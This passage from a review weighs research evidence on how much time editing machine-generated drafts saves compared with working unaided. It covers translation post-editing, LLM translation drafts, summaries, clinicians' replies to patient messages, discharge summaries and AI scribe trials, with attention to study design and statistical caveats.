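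The researchers had already removed a tenth translator, who left 68% of the drafts untouched. This was sensible if the translator wasn't really checking them, but the researchers had to distinguish efficient work from careless work. Someone who accepts a quarter of the drafts unchanged may be avoiding needless changes or missing errors.

In the study's small quality check, five evaluators compared 47 pairs of sentences, each with a post-edited translation and an unaided one of different origin. They often declared a tie and otherwise slightly preferred the post-edited version, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence that post-editing didn't lower average quality, but the check included too few sentences from each person to show whether the fastest translators left more errors.

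### Specialised texts and advertising

Post-editing often saves translators more time on technical texts than on general ones. *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019) tested this with 30 postgraduate translation students working from English into Chinese. The technical texts were a patient leaflet and a dishwasher manual, and the general ones were promotional texts for Coca-Cola and Starbucks. Each text was about 150 words long, and Google Translate produced the drafts in May 2017.

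Post-editing saved more than three seconds per word on the specialised texts. It was also faster on the promotional texts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Jia and colleagues suggest that a draft of a manual supplies technical terms that the student would otherwise have to look up. A brochure has fewer such terms, and the students spent more time polishing its style. Evaluators had given the raw draft of the promotional text they examined higher scores than the draft of the manual, but the promotional draft took longer to finish because it needed more work from the editor.

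The study used only two texts of each type, so something about those texts other than their type could explain the result. The students also worked on all the specialised texts in the first session and all the promotional ones a week later. Practice should have made them faster in the second session, so it probably doesn't explain why post-editing brochures was slow.

Screen recordings showed that six students had run the whole source text through a machine translator when they were supposed to translate it unaided. Jia and colleagues excluded those tasks. Without the recordings, the unaided baseline would have included some post-editing, and the machine drafts would probably have seemed to save less time.

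Four evaluators scored a sample of the finished sentences for fluency and accuracy and found no significant difference between the conditions. But when they had to choose the best version of each sentence, they picked an unaided translation 60% of the time and a post-edited one 34%, although each condition supplied three of the seven candidates. The post-editing guidelines may partly explain this preference, because they allowed a style that was "not as good" as a native-speaking translator's and so let the editors stop earlier. The evaluators' scores also agreed barely more often than chance would predict, which makes the finding of equal quality less convincing.

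Another reason for caution is that students' unaided speed is still changing. In *Translation and post-editing time (time on task)*, a later chapter of Lesznyák's study of trainees, eight students took an average of 53 minutes to translate a text at the start of their training and 45 minutes at the end, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. If the improvement is real, a draft that took 45 minutes to correct would have saved these students 15% of their time at the start and none at the end, unless they had also become faster editors.

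### Ranking translation systems by editing time

A company choosing between two translation systems may not need to measure how long translation takes without a machine draft, because it only wants to know which system's drafts are quicker to correct. Editing time can show this if the difference between the systems is large enough to detect despite the differences between editors.

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, built nine English–Spanish translation systems that deliberately differed in quality. They trained the best system on 14.7 million sentences and each of the others on half as much data as the one before, down to 57,000 sentences. The systems scored between 24.9 and 30.4 on BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

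Nine professionals corrected news stories. Each worked on roughly equal amounts of text from every system and never saw the same sentence twice. For each extra BLEU point, editing time fell by 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4%, which adds up to 2 minutes 40 seconds on a 1,000-word text.

The best system's drafts took 4.06 seconds per word to correct, 19% less than the worst system's, which took 5.03. After editing, a quarter of the worst system's sentences fell below the researchers' quality threshold. The ranking of the systems in between was less reliable, and the system with the second-highest BLEU score ranked fifth on editing time.

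Editing time varied far more between editors than between systems. The fastest editor took 2.86 seconds per word and the slowest took 6.36. Replacing the slowest editor with the fastest would therefore have saved 55% of the time, whereas using over 250 times as much training data saved 19%. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found no link between an editor's speed and the quality of the result.

Zouhar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 13 neural English–Czech systems, whose BLEU scores ranged from 25.4 to 37.6, and found a much less consistent relationship between score and editing time. Across all 13 systems, each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.04 seconds more editing per word, but among the best eight it was associated with 0.51 seconds less. The researchers take these figures as a sign of how uncertain the relationship is, and advise companies not to expect a small improvement in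 automatic scores to save much editing time.

Some individual results are hard to explain by draft quality. Drafts from the system with the lowest BLEU score took 5.13 seconds per word to correct, while drafts from two systems that both scored about 37.4 took 5.41 and 6.45. Translating unaided took 6.00 seconds per word, which was faster than correcting the drafts of six systems and slower than correcting those of the other seven.

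The way the researchers divided the work among editors probably explains part of this. In the Spanish experiment, a slow editor raised the editing times of all nine systems about equally. In the Czech experiment, each system had its own combination of eight editors. If two equally good systems went to separate groups of eight editors who varied as much as the nine Spanish ones did, the systems' average times would differ by at least half a second per word in nearly half of cases. Half a second is more than half the gap between the best and worst Spanish systems. The Czech groups overlapped, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

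The Czech editors' times still distinguished very good drafts from the rest. The editors unknowingly corrected some human translations too, which took 3.17 seconds per word, 47% less time than translating unaided. Drafts from every machine system took longer to correct. In *DivEMT*, each translator corrected drafts from both Google and mBART-50, and Google's were clearly faster to edit overall. Editing time can therefore separate systems that differ a lot, especially if every editor works with all of them. Ranking systems of similar quality takes many more editors than these studies had.

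A company comparing languages can't use BLEU in place of post-editing time. In *DivEMT*, Google's Vietnamese drafts had the highest BLEU score (45) but saved the least time, while its Dutch drafts had the lowest score (29) and saved the most. BLEU depends partly on how a language divides its text into words, so scores may not be comparable across languages.

The number of edits also depends on the editor, as speed did in *QE4PE*. Minder and colleagues found that their translators made about 8 edits per 100 words of scientific abstracts, while the specialists made over 10 more than that.

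### Drafts from large language models

All these drafts came from programs built only for translation. Many translators now start from the output of a general language model, and there is much less evidence on the time this saves. Of three timing studies from 2025 and 2026 (there are probably others), only one includes unaided translation, while the other two only compare machine drafts with one another.

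*Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025) had four professionals translate an excerpt from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* from English into Italian. The excerpt was split into four parts. Each translator translated one part unaided and corrected machine translations of the other three, each produced by a different model. Across the four translators, every part was translated once unaided and corrected once from each model's output.

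| Starting point | Total time (minutes) | Time saving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64 | 44% |
| Mistral-7B, trained further on fiction | 87 | 25% |
| No draft | 116 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 | −4% |

Castaldo and colleagues' figures show that correcting GPT-3.5's drafts took slightly longer than translating unaided, although their text states that unaided translation took longest. GPT-3.5's drafts needed about as many edits as GPT-4's (52 per 100 words, compared with 54) but took nearly twice as long to correct. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's errors were harder to fix.

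A small Mistral model beat GPT-3.5 after training on 30,000 passages of literary translation, which suggests that how well a model suits the text can matter more than its size. But each total time combines four pieces of work by four people, so one slow session could change the ranking. Translators could also read the text before the clock started. If they read the drafts then too, the recorded times leave out some of the post-editing work.

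The researchers also counted how often translators departed creatively from the original wording, and combined that count with an automatic quality score. Translations that began as GPT-4 drafts scored 26.5% and unaided ones 25.5%, so the faster work was not obviously less creative. However, an automatic score is a poor measure of a novel's quality, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier and much larger experiment, recruited 300 experienced translators and assigned them language models of different abilities. Everyone first translated a text without AI or other software, and the researchers excluded the later results of those who did this badly. They paid a $2 bonus for each later task that scored at least six out of seven. Because the unaided task always came first, practice could distort comparisons between it and the later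 tasks, but not comparisons between models.

Studies of newer models have mostly reported data on edits. In *APEX-VW*, Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) had professionals correct Spanish translations of British health-service documents, including drafts that GPT-5 produced in April 2026. The two GPT-5 documents received 34 and 39 edits per 100 words, while the one from the translation program DeepL received only 10. However, the systems translated different documents, and Escribe and colleagues warn against using the figures as a ranking. One linguist corrected the drafts from DeepL and ModernMT, making between 6 and 10 edits per 100 words, and another corrected those from GPT-5 and Language Weaver, making between 34 and 55. The gap may therefore have as much to do with the two linguists as with the four systems.

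## Results for summaries, clinical documents and other writing

A translator can check a draft while working through the source, but the editor of a summary has to read the whole source first. Lai and colleagues tested whether a draft summary is still useful.

### Summaries of news and Reddit posts

The 72 participants were freelancers with experience in writing, journalism or communication. Half of them summarised British news articles, which averaged 223 words, and half summarised Reddit posts in which people describe their own embarrassing mistakes, which averaged 244. In each half, 12 people wrote unaided, 12 edited drafts from a summarisation model called Pegasus, and 12 edited drafts by a human. For news, the human drafts were the introductory sentences the journalist had written, and for Reddit they were the "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) with which the user had summed up the post.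 Each participant summarised ten texts, and 113 crowd workers rated the resulting 720 summaries along with the unedited drafts.

On Reddit posts, people who edited human drafts took significantly longer than people who wrote unaided (p = 0.03) or edited Pegasus drafts (p = 0.02). The unaided summaries also got significantly higher ratings than those edited from either kind of draft. On news articles, people with Pegasus drafts appeared to be fastest, but none of the differences in time between pairs of conditions was significant (p = 0.11 against unaided writing and 0.08 against human drafts). Unaided summaries again had the highest average rating, but the difference was not significant.

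Even the statistically significant results are less certain than they look. The published test statistics match an analysis that treats the 360 summaries for each type of text as independent, although only 36 people wrote them, so one slow writer would count as ten separate slow results.

Reading time also limits how large any saving could be. Participants spent about 3 minutes 24 seconds on each text, and at their average reading speed, about 40 seconds of that, or a fifth, would go to reading it once. A draft that cut the rest of the work by 25% would therefore reduce the total time by only 20%. A careful editor will read parts of the text twice, which makes the saving smaller still.

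Many of the Reddit drafts were badly written, and some contained details that weren't in the post, because the person who wrote them knew what had happened. An editor has to search the post for such a detail and, when they can't find it, decide whether they have missed something. A participant who does this and then rewrites the draft anyway would have done better without it. One participant said a draft had "clouded my memory" of the passage, and preferred to write a summary first and look at the draft afterwards, which takes the full writing time plus the time to read the draft. Others rewrote good drafts to suit their own style, and Lai and colleagues found no strong link between the quality of a draft and the number of edits it received.

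For news, the crowd workers rated the Pegasus drafts below the journalists' sentences, but the Pegasus drafts seemed quicker to edit. This may be because a journalist's opening sentence can contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so an editor can't confirm them.

Half of the participants who summarised news said they lacked background knowledge, for instance about cricket or the British government, compared with 8% of those who summarised Reddit posts. Lai and colleagues think drafts helped people without this knowledge by giving them a starting point. That is plausible, but somebody who doesn't follow cricket would also struggle to notice errors in a summary of a match.

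Pegasus dates from 2020, so a current model would probably produce different speed and quality results. In a later study of 100 hospital admissions, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of each patient's stay to meet a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the text in summaries written by a language model and 44.8% in those written by another physician. The study measured edits, not minutes, but it suggests that a human draft is no longer a safe estimate of the best a machine could produce.

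### Replies to patients' messages

A patient's message is usually much shorter than an article, so a doctor answering one has little to read unless software adds a draft reply. Hospital record systems began offering these drafts in 2023, and researchers can use the systems' logs to time reading and writing separately.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test at the University of California San Diego. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who never got drafts. The log covered 10,679 replies. Reading time ran from opening the message to clicking the button that starts a reply, so it included any time spent on the draft.

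With drafts available, reading time rose by 21.8% (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Writing time fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise. Before they had drafts, the volunteers typically spent about 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing, so the estimates amount to roughly six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing. The replies also became 17.9% longer.

A Dutch university hospital got a similar result with GPT-4 in 2024. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 clinicians in 14 specialties, who sent 919 replies. For each message, the clinician saw a draft and could start from it or from a blank page. The figures are medians, so the reading and writing times don't add up to the total.

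| How the reply started | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
| Draft, at least 10% kept | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

When clinicians kept a reasonable part of the draft, they wrote faster but spent longer reading first, and their total time was not significantly different from starting blank (p = 0.69). They kept that much in only 43% of the replies they started from a draft. In the other 57%, they replaced nearly everything and took about 14 seconds longer than with a blank page. Weighting the two median times by how often each case occurred gives about 163 seconds per reply, 4% longer than starting blank. This figure is rough because medians can't strictly be averaged this way, but it shows how time lost on discarded drafts can cancel a small saving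 on the others.

Replies started from a blank page are an imperfect baseline. Clinicians could see the draft before rejecting it, so they may have spent some of their reading time on it. They also chose which messages to answer from a draft, and those messages may have been easier or harder to answer than the rest. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, although the software gave every specialty the same instructions.

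Replies with a useful draft were also about 60% longer. The draft appears to save 39% of the time per word, but it saves under 3% of the time per reply. Patients may like the extra sentences but may also find them harder to get through. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues didn't ask them, so time per reply is the safer measure.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports on a larger log, from a system that also drafted replies nobody needed. From October 2023 to August 2024, 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts offered to them. According to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, a reply took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 from scratch, a saving of 7%.

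But the software wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of messages got no reply. Out of 100 messages, about 20 led to a reply, and about four of those replies started from a draft. The clinicians saved 24 seconds on each of those four, or about a minute and a half in total. Spending one second on each of the 100 drafts would have taken longer than that. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The researchers can't tell from the log how often clinicians read a draft that they didn't use.

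### When the doctor accepts the draft unchanged

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned the drafts instead of letting doctors choose. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three doctors answered each question, one writing from scratch, one editing a draft from GPT-4o, and one telling the model what to change. The order of the three methods varied between doctors. A timer ran throughout, and doctors could pause it only for interruptions.

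Writing took an average of 52.0 seconds and editing took 27.9, a saving of 46%. However, the doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took an average of 50.2 seconds, hardly less than writing. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts that the doctors accepted without changes.

Twenty-one seconds is roughly long enough to read a question and a 60-word draft once. Whether that counts as checking depends on what the doctors were looking for. One doctor admitted to editing only in cases of strong disagreement. This doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft sentence that gave one week because it was "not completely wrong".

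The ratings don't suggest that this did much damage. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, scored the edited answers higher than the handwritten ones for accuracy, completeness and safety. They rated seven edited answers and 14 handwritten ones as harmful. The edited answers may have scored higher partly because they were longer, averaging 335 characters compared with 90. One handwritten answer told the patient to follow the doctor's instructions, when the patient had asked what those instructions were. Doctors answering real patients might have written more and taken longer.

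When doctors asked the model to correct a draft, they took 85 seconds on average, significantly longer than when they wrote an answer themselves. They had to work out an instruction, wait, and read the answer again to see whether it had worked. Two of the answers needed seven instructions.

Burdick, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), reports that physicians estimate they save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and suspects that a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft might as well start again. Both figures are impressions, as the Dartmouth researchers have not yet measured actual editing time (Patient Care Online, 2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025, reports that measured time savings were inconsistent,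 though many clinicians felt less burdened.

### Discharge summaries and referrals

A generated draft should be able to save more time on a discharge summary than on a message, because the doctor has to collect facts for the summary from many pages of the record. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, tested such drafts in a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen ophthalmology doctors wrote a discharge summary and then a referral for each of six invented patient records. Eight started from drafts by a small Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which extracted facts from the record and put them into a template. The other nine filled in the same template themselves and could copy text from the record.

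That is a stronger baseline than a blank page, and much closer to what hospital doctors do. They worked in a web application that recorded the times. Specialists then rated each document from 0 to 10 without being told who had written it or how.

| | Discharge summary | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided time | about 446 seconds | about 170 seconds |
| Change with a draft (95% interval) | −59 seconds (−151 to +32) | +53 seconds (−7 to +113) |
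| Rating, written unaided | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Rating, edited draft | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Rating, unedited draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Neither difference in time was statistically significant. If the estimates are right, a draft saved about 13% of the time on the summary, or a minute, but added about a third to the time on the referral. For a patient who needs both documents, drafts would save about six seconds in ten minutes, so a hospital that timed only the summaries would overestimate the saving.

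Takayama and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis that treats every document as independent. Both results become significant in this analysis (p = 0.047 and 0.002), but assuming independence overstates their certainty, as it did in the consultation-note study.

Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals vary more from doctor to doctor, so a rigid template needs more rewriting. The fixed order of the tasks may also have contributed. The unaided doctors had gone through the whole record to write the summary just before they started the referral, while doctors who had only corrected a summary may have known the case less well. The trial can't separate these explanations, because nobody wrote the referral first.

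The case for using the drafts in Kyoto therefore depends on quality. Edited drafts scored about a point higher than documents the doctors wrote unaided, though only the difference for referrals was significant in the main analysis. The unedited drafts scored lowest, so the doctors' editing improved them. Only one specialist rated each case. The specialists also correctly guessed how 56% to 76% of the clinicians' documents had been produced, so the ratings weren't completely blind.

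A Stanford pilot, described in *MedAgentBrief*, used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on real patients. Each night the program read all the signed notes from a hospital stay and emailed the physician a draft summary. Over 384 discharges between August and October 2025, physicians used its text in 57% of final summaries, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). They believed it saved them more than ten minutes per summary. The health record's logs did not show a saving that large, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*.

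Physicians who gave detailed feedback on 100 of the Stanford drafts found omissions in 25% and inaccuracies in 20%. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a draft that said a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the treatment was already complete and the tablets were a precaution for an unrelated condition. Each statement in such a draft can be true, so the physician has to know the case or go back to the notes to see what is missing. A physician may feel that the draft saved them the writing and not notice how long they spent searching the notes.

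The choice of unit matters here, as it did with messages. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a German trial of AI-drafted conclusions for discharge letters, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) used words per minute as a main outcome. A wordier draft would raise that figure even if each letter took as long as before. Their other main outcome, the number of revisions required by the supervising senior physician, is a useful check because it comes from the hospital's ordinary work and doesn't need a panel of raters. However, clinicians chose whether to use the software, so users and non-users may have differed from the start.

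### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the visit note from it, much like the models in the consultation-note study. Those models saved about a third of the doctors' time in a quiet test with three doctors. Two randomised trials published in late 2025 tested commercial scribes with working doctors in clinics.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers assigned the physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla or usual practice for two months. They used electronic health record logs to compare the time each physician spent in notes with that physician's earlier time.

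The second, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), covers 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's clinics, who were randomly assigned to start using a scribe from the company Abridge in one of three waves. In this stepped-wedge design, everyone eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The analysis can adjust for changes over time that affect everyone.

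The table also includes a cohort study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, in which physicians chose at each visit whether to use the scribe. The Wisconsin figures come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* and are converted from hours.

| Scribe and setting | Compared with | Change in documentation time | 95% interval |
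|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla, Los Angeles | Physicians without a scribe | −9.5% | −17.2% to −1.8% |
| DAX, Los Angeles | Physicians without a scribe | −1.7% | −9.4% to +5.9% |
| Abridge, Wisconsin | Practitioners still waiting, and the same people earlier | −22 minutes a day | −33 to −10 |
| Emergency department | Visits without the scribe | −73 seconds a visit | −81 to −64 |

The Los Angeles savings are small in absolute terms. Nabla's users cut 23 seconds more per note than the control group did, and DAX's users cut five seconds more, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*.

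One reason is that physicians turned Nabla on in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, but the trial averages over all visits. That average is the right measure of what a clinic gains by buying licences. If Nabla made no difference to the other 70% of notes, and the visits where physicians used it were otherwise typical, it saved about 32% (9.5/29.5) of the time on each note it drafted. This is close to the 28% estimated in the emergency department by directly comparing visits with and without the scribe. But both assumptions are doubtful, and the same division applied to the ends of Nabla's interval gives a range of 6% to 58%.

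The emergency department figure may also reflect physicians' choices about when to use the scribe. They may turn it on for patients who can describe a simple problem clearly and leave it off for those who arrive confused with a long history. Unadjusted documentation time averaged 173 seconds with the scribe and 254 without. Adjusting for the patient's urgency and other recorded features reduced the gap from 81 seconds to 73, but the record doesn't contain everything a physician notices about a patient. The study also counted only documentation done during the shift, so a note finished at home would appear to have taken less time than it did.

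A before-and-after comparison without a control group can mislead, even with thousands of doctors. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users, but also from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users in the same organisation. Subtracting the non-users' decrease reduces the apparent saving from 30 seconds per note to 12.

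### What the scribe trials measure besides editing

None of these figures compares editing a note with writing one from scratch. Before the Wisconsin trial, 85% of the practitioners used templates, 59% used the dictation program Fluency Direct and 18% had human scribes, and many combined several methods. A template already supplies much of the routine wording that a generated draft would, and dictation removes much of the typing. Including these methods in the baseline helps explain why the savings are smaller than in laboratory tests, and it isn't a flaw in the trial.

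A scribe also lets doctors look at the patient during the visit and read the draft later. Many doctors without one type while the patient is talking, and the log records some of that as time in notes. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that documentation took up 36.3% of simulated primary-care visits without a scribe and 11.2% with one, which is the source of its headline 69.1% reduction. Yet the visits were not significantly shorter. If a 20-minute visit contains seven minutes of documentation and the scribe removes five of them, the visit should last 15 minutes unless the doctor and patient use the time for something else.

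Clinicians may well use the time they save to talk with patients. Patients interviewed during the Wisconsin trial described their clinicians as more attentive and said that they got clearer explanations. This use of the time would disappoint an employer that wanted an extra appointment each morning, but probably not a patient.

For the same reason, time saved on notes doesn't translate directly into a shorter working day. The Wisconsin researchers first found that work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day (interval 5 to 54 minutes). When they removed the highest 3% of daily figures, the estimate dropped to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant. They had scaled each person's record use to an eight-hour day, which can produce absurd values. Someone with one hour of appointments who then spent 30 minutes on notes at home would appear to have done four hours of evening work.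 The estimated reduction in time spent on notes changed little in a similar check, from 22 minutes a day to 20.

A later study in JAMA followed AI scribe use at five US hospitals for more than two years. Clinicians with scribes spent less time on documentation and saw slightly more patients, according to TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time*. RheumNow reports that their use of electronic health records outside working hours didn't differ significantly from that of clinicians without scribes. Each extra patient requires another note, so a doctor can save time on every note and still finish at the usual hour.

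Doctors' own impressions of the time saved are more favourable than the measurements. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes in the logs, or about 68 minutes over five days, but most clinicians surveyed reported saving hours of record work each week outside clinic hours. The gap is harder to explain because the logs covered only frequent users, who should have saved the most, while the survey covered everyone.

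Physicians' impressions may reflect something other than time. In Wisconsin, exhaustion and detachment from work, one of the outcomes the trial was designed to test, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62). In Los Angeles, scores for exhaustion and mental load also improved with both scribes, including DAX, which had no clear effect on time. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool could have influenced their answers. Still, a doctor who no longer has to type while listening could be less tired after the same number of minutes.

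The evidence on note quality is weaker than the evidence on time. Physicians in Los Angeles said that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally", but they could report only the errors they noticed, and doctors in the simulation with faulty drafts missed two-thirds of the errors. In Wisconsin, a language model gave 7,966 notes an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Afshar and Baumann report these averages for the whole sample, so they don't show whether notes from the scribe were better or worse than the others. Professional coders did compare the two groups on how well the notes supported the diagnosis codes used for billing, and gave scribe-drafted notes 6.87 out of 10 and the rest 5.94. Those scores don't show whether the notes included what the next doctor needs to know.

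### Other professional writing

Outside medicine, the best-known early result comes from a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and brief reports, and offered half of them ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher.

The participants could use ChatGPT however they liked, for ideas or for a full draft, so the 40% is the effect of having the tool, not of editing a given text. The tasks were also self-contained, since someone writing a press release about an invented product has no contract to consult and no colleague to ask whether a figure is correct. Such checks took up most of the remaining time when specialists in Hong Kong reviewed generated exam questions. An office that writes mainly from its own records will probably get results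 closer to those for the discharge summaries than to those for the press releases.
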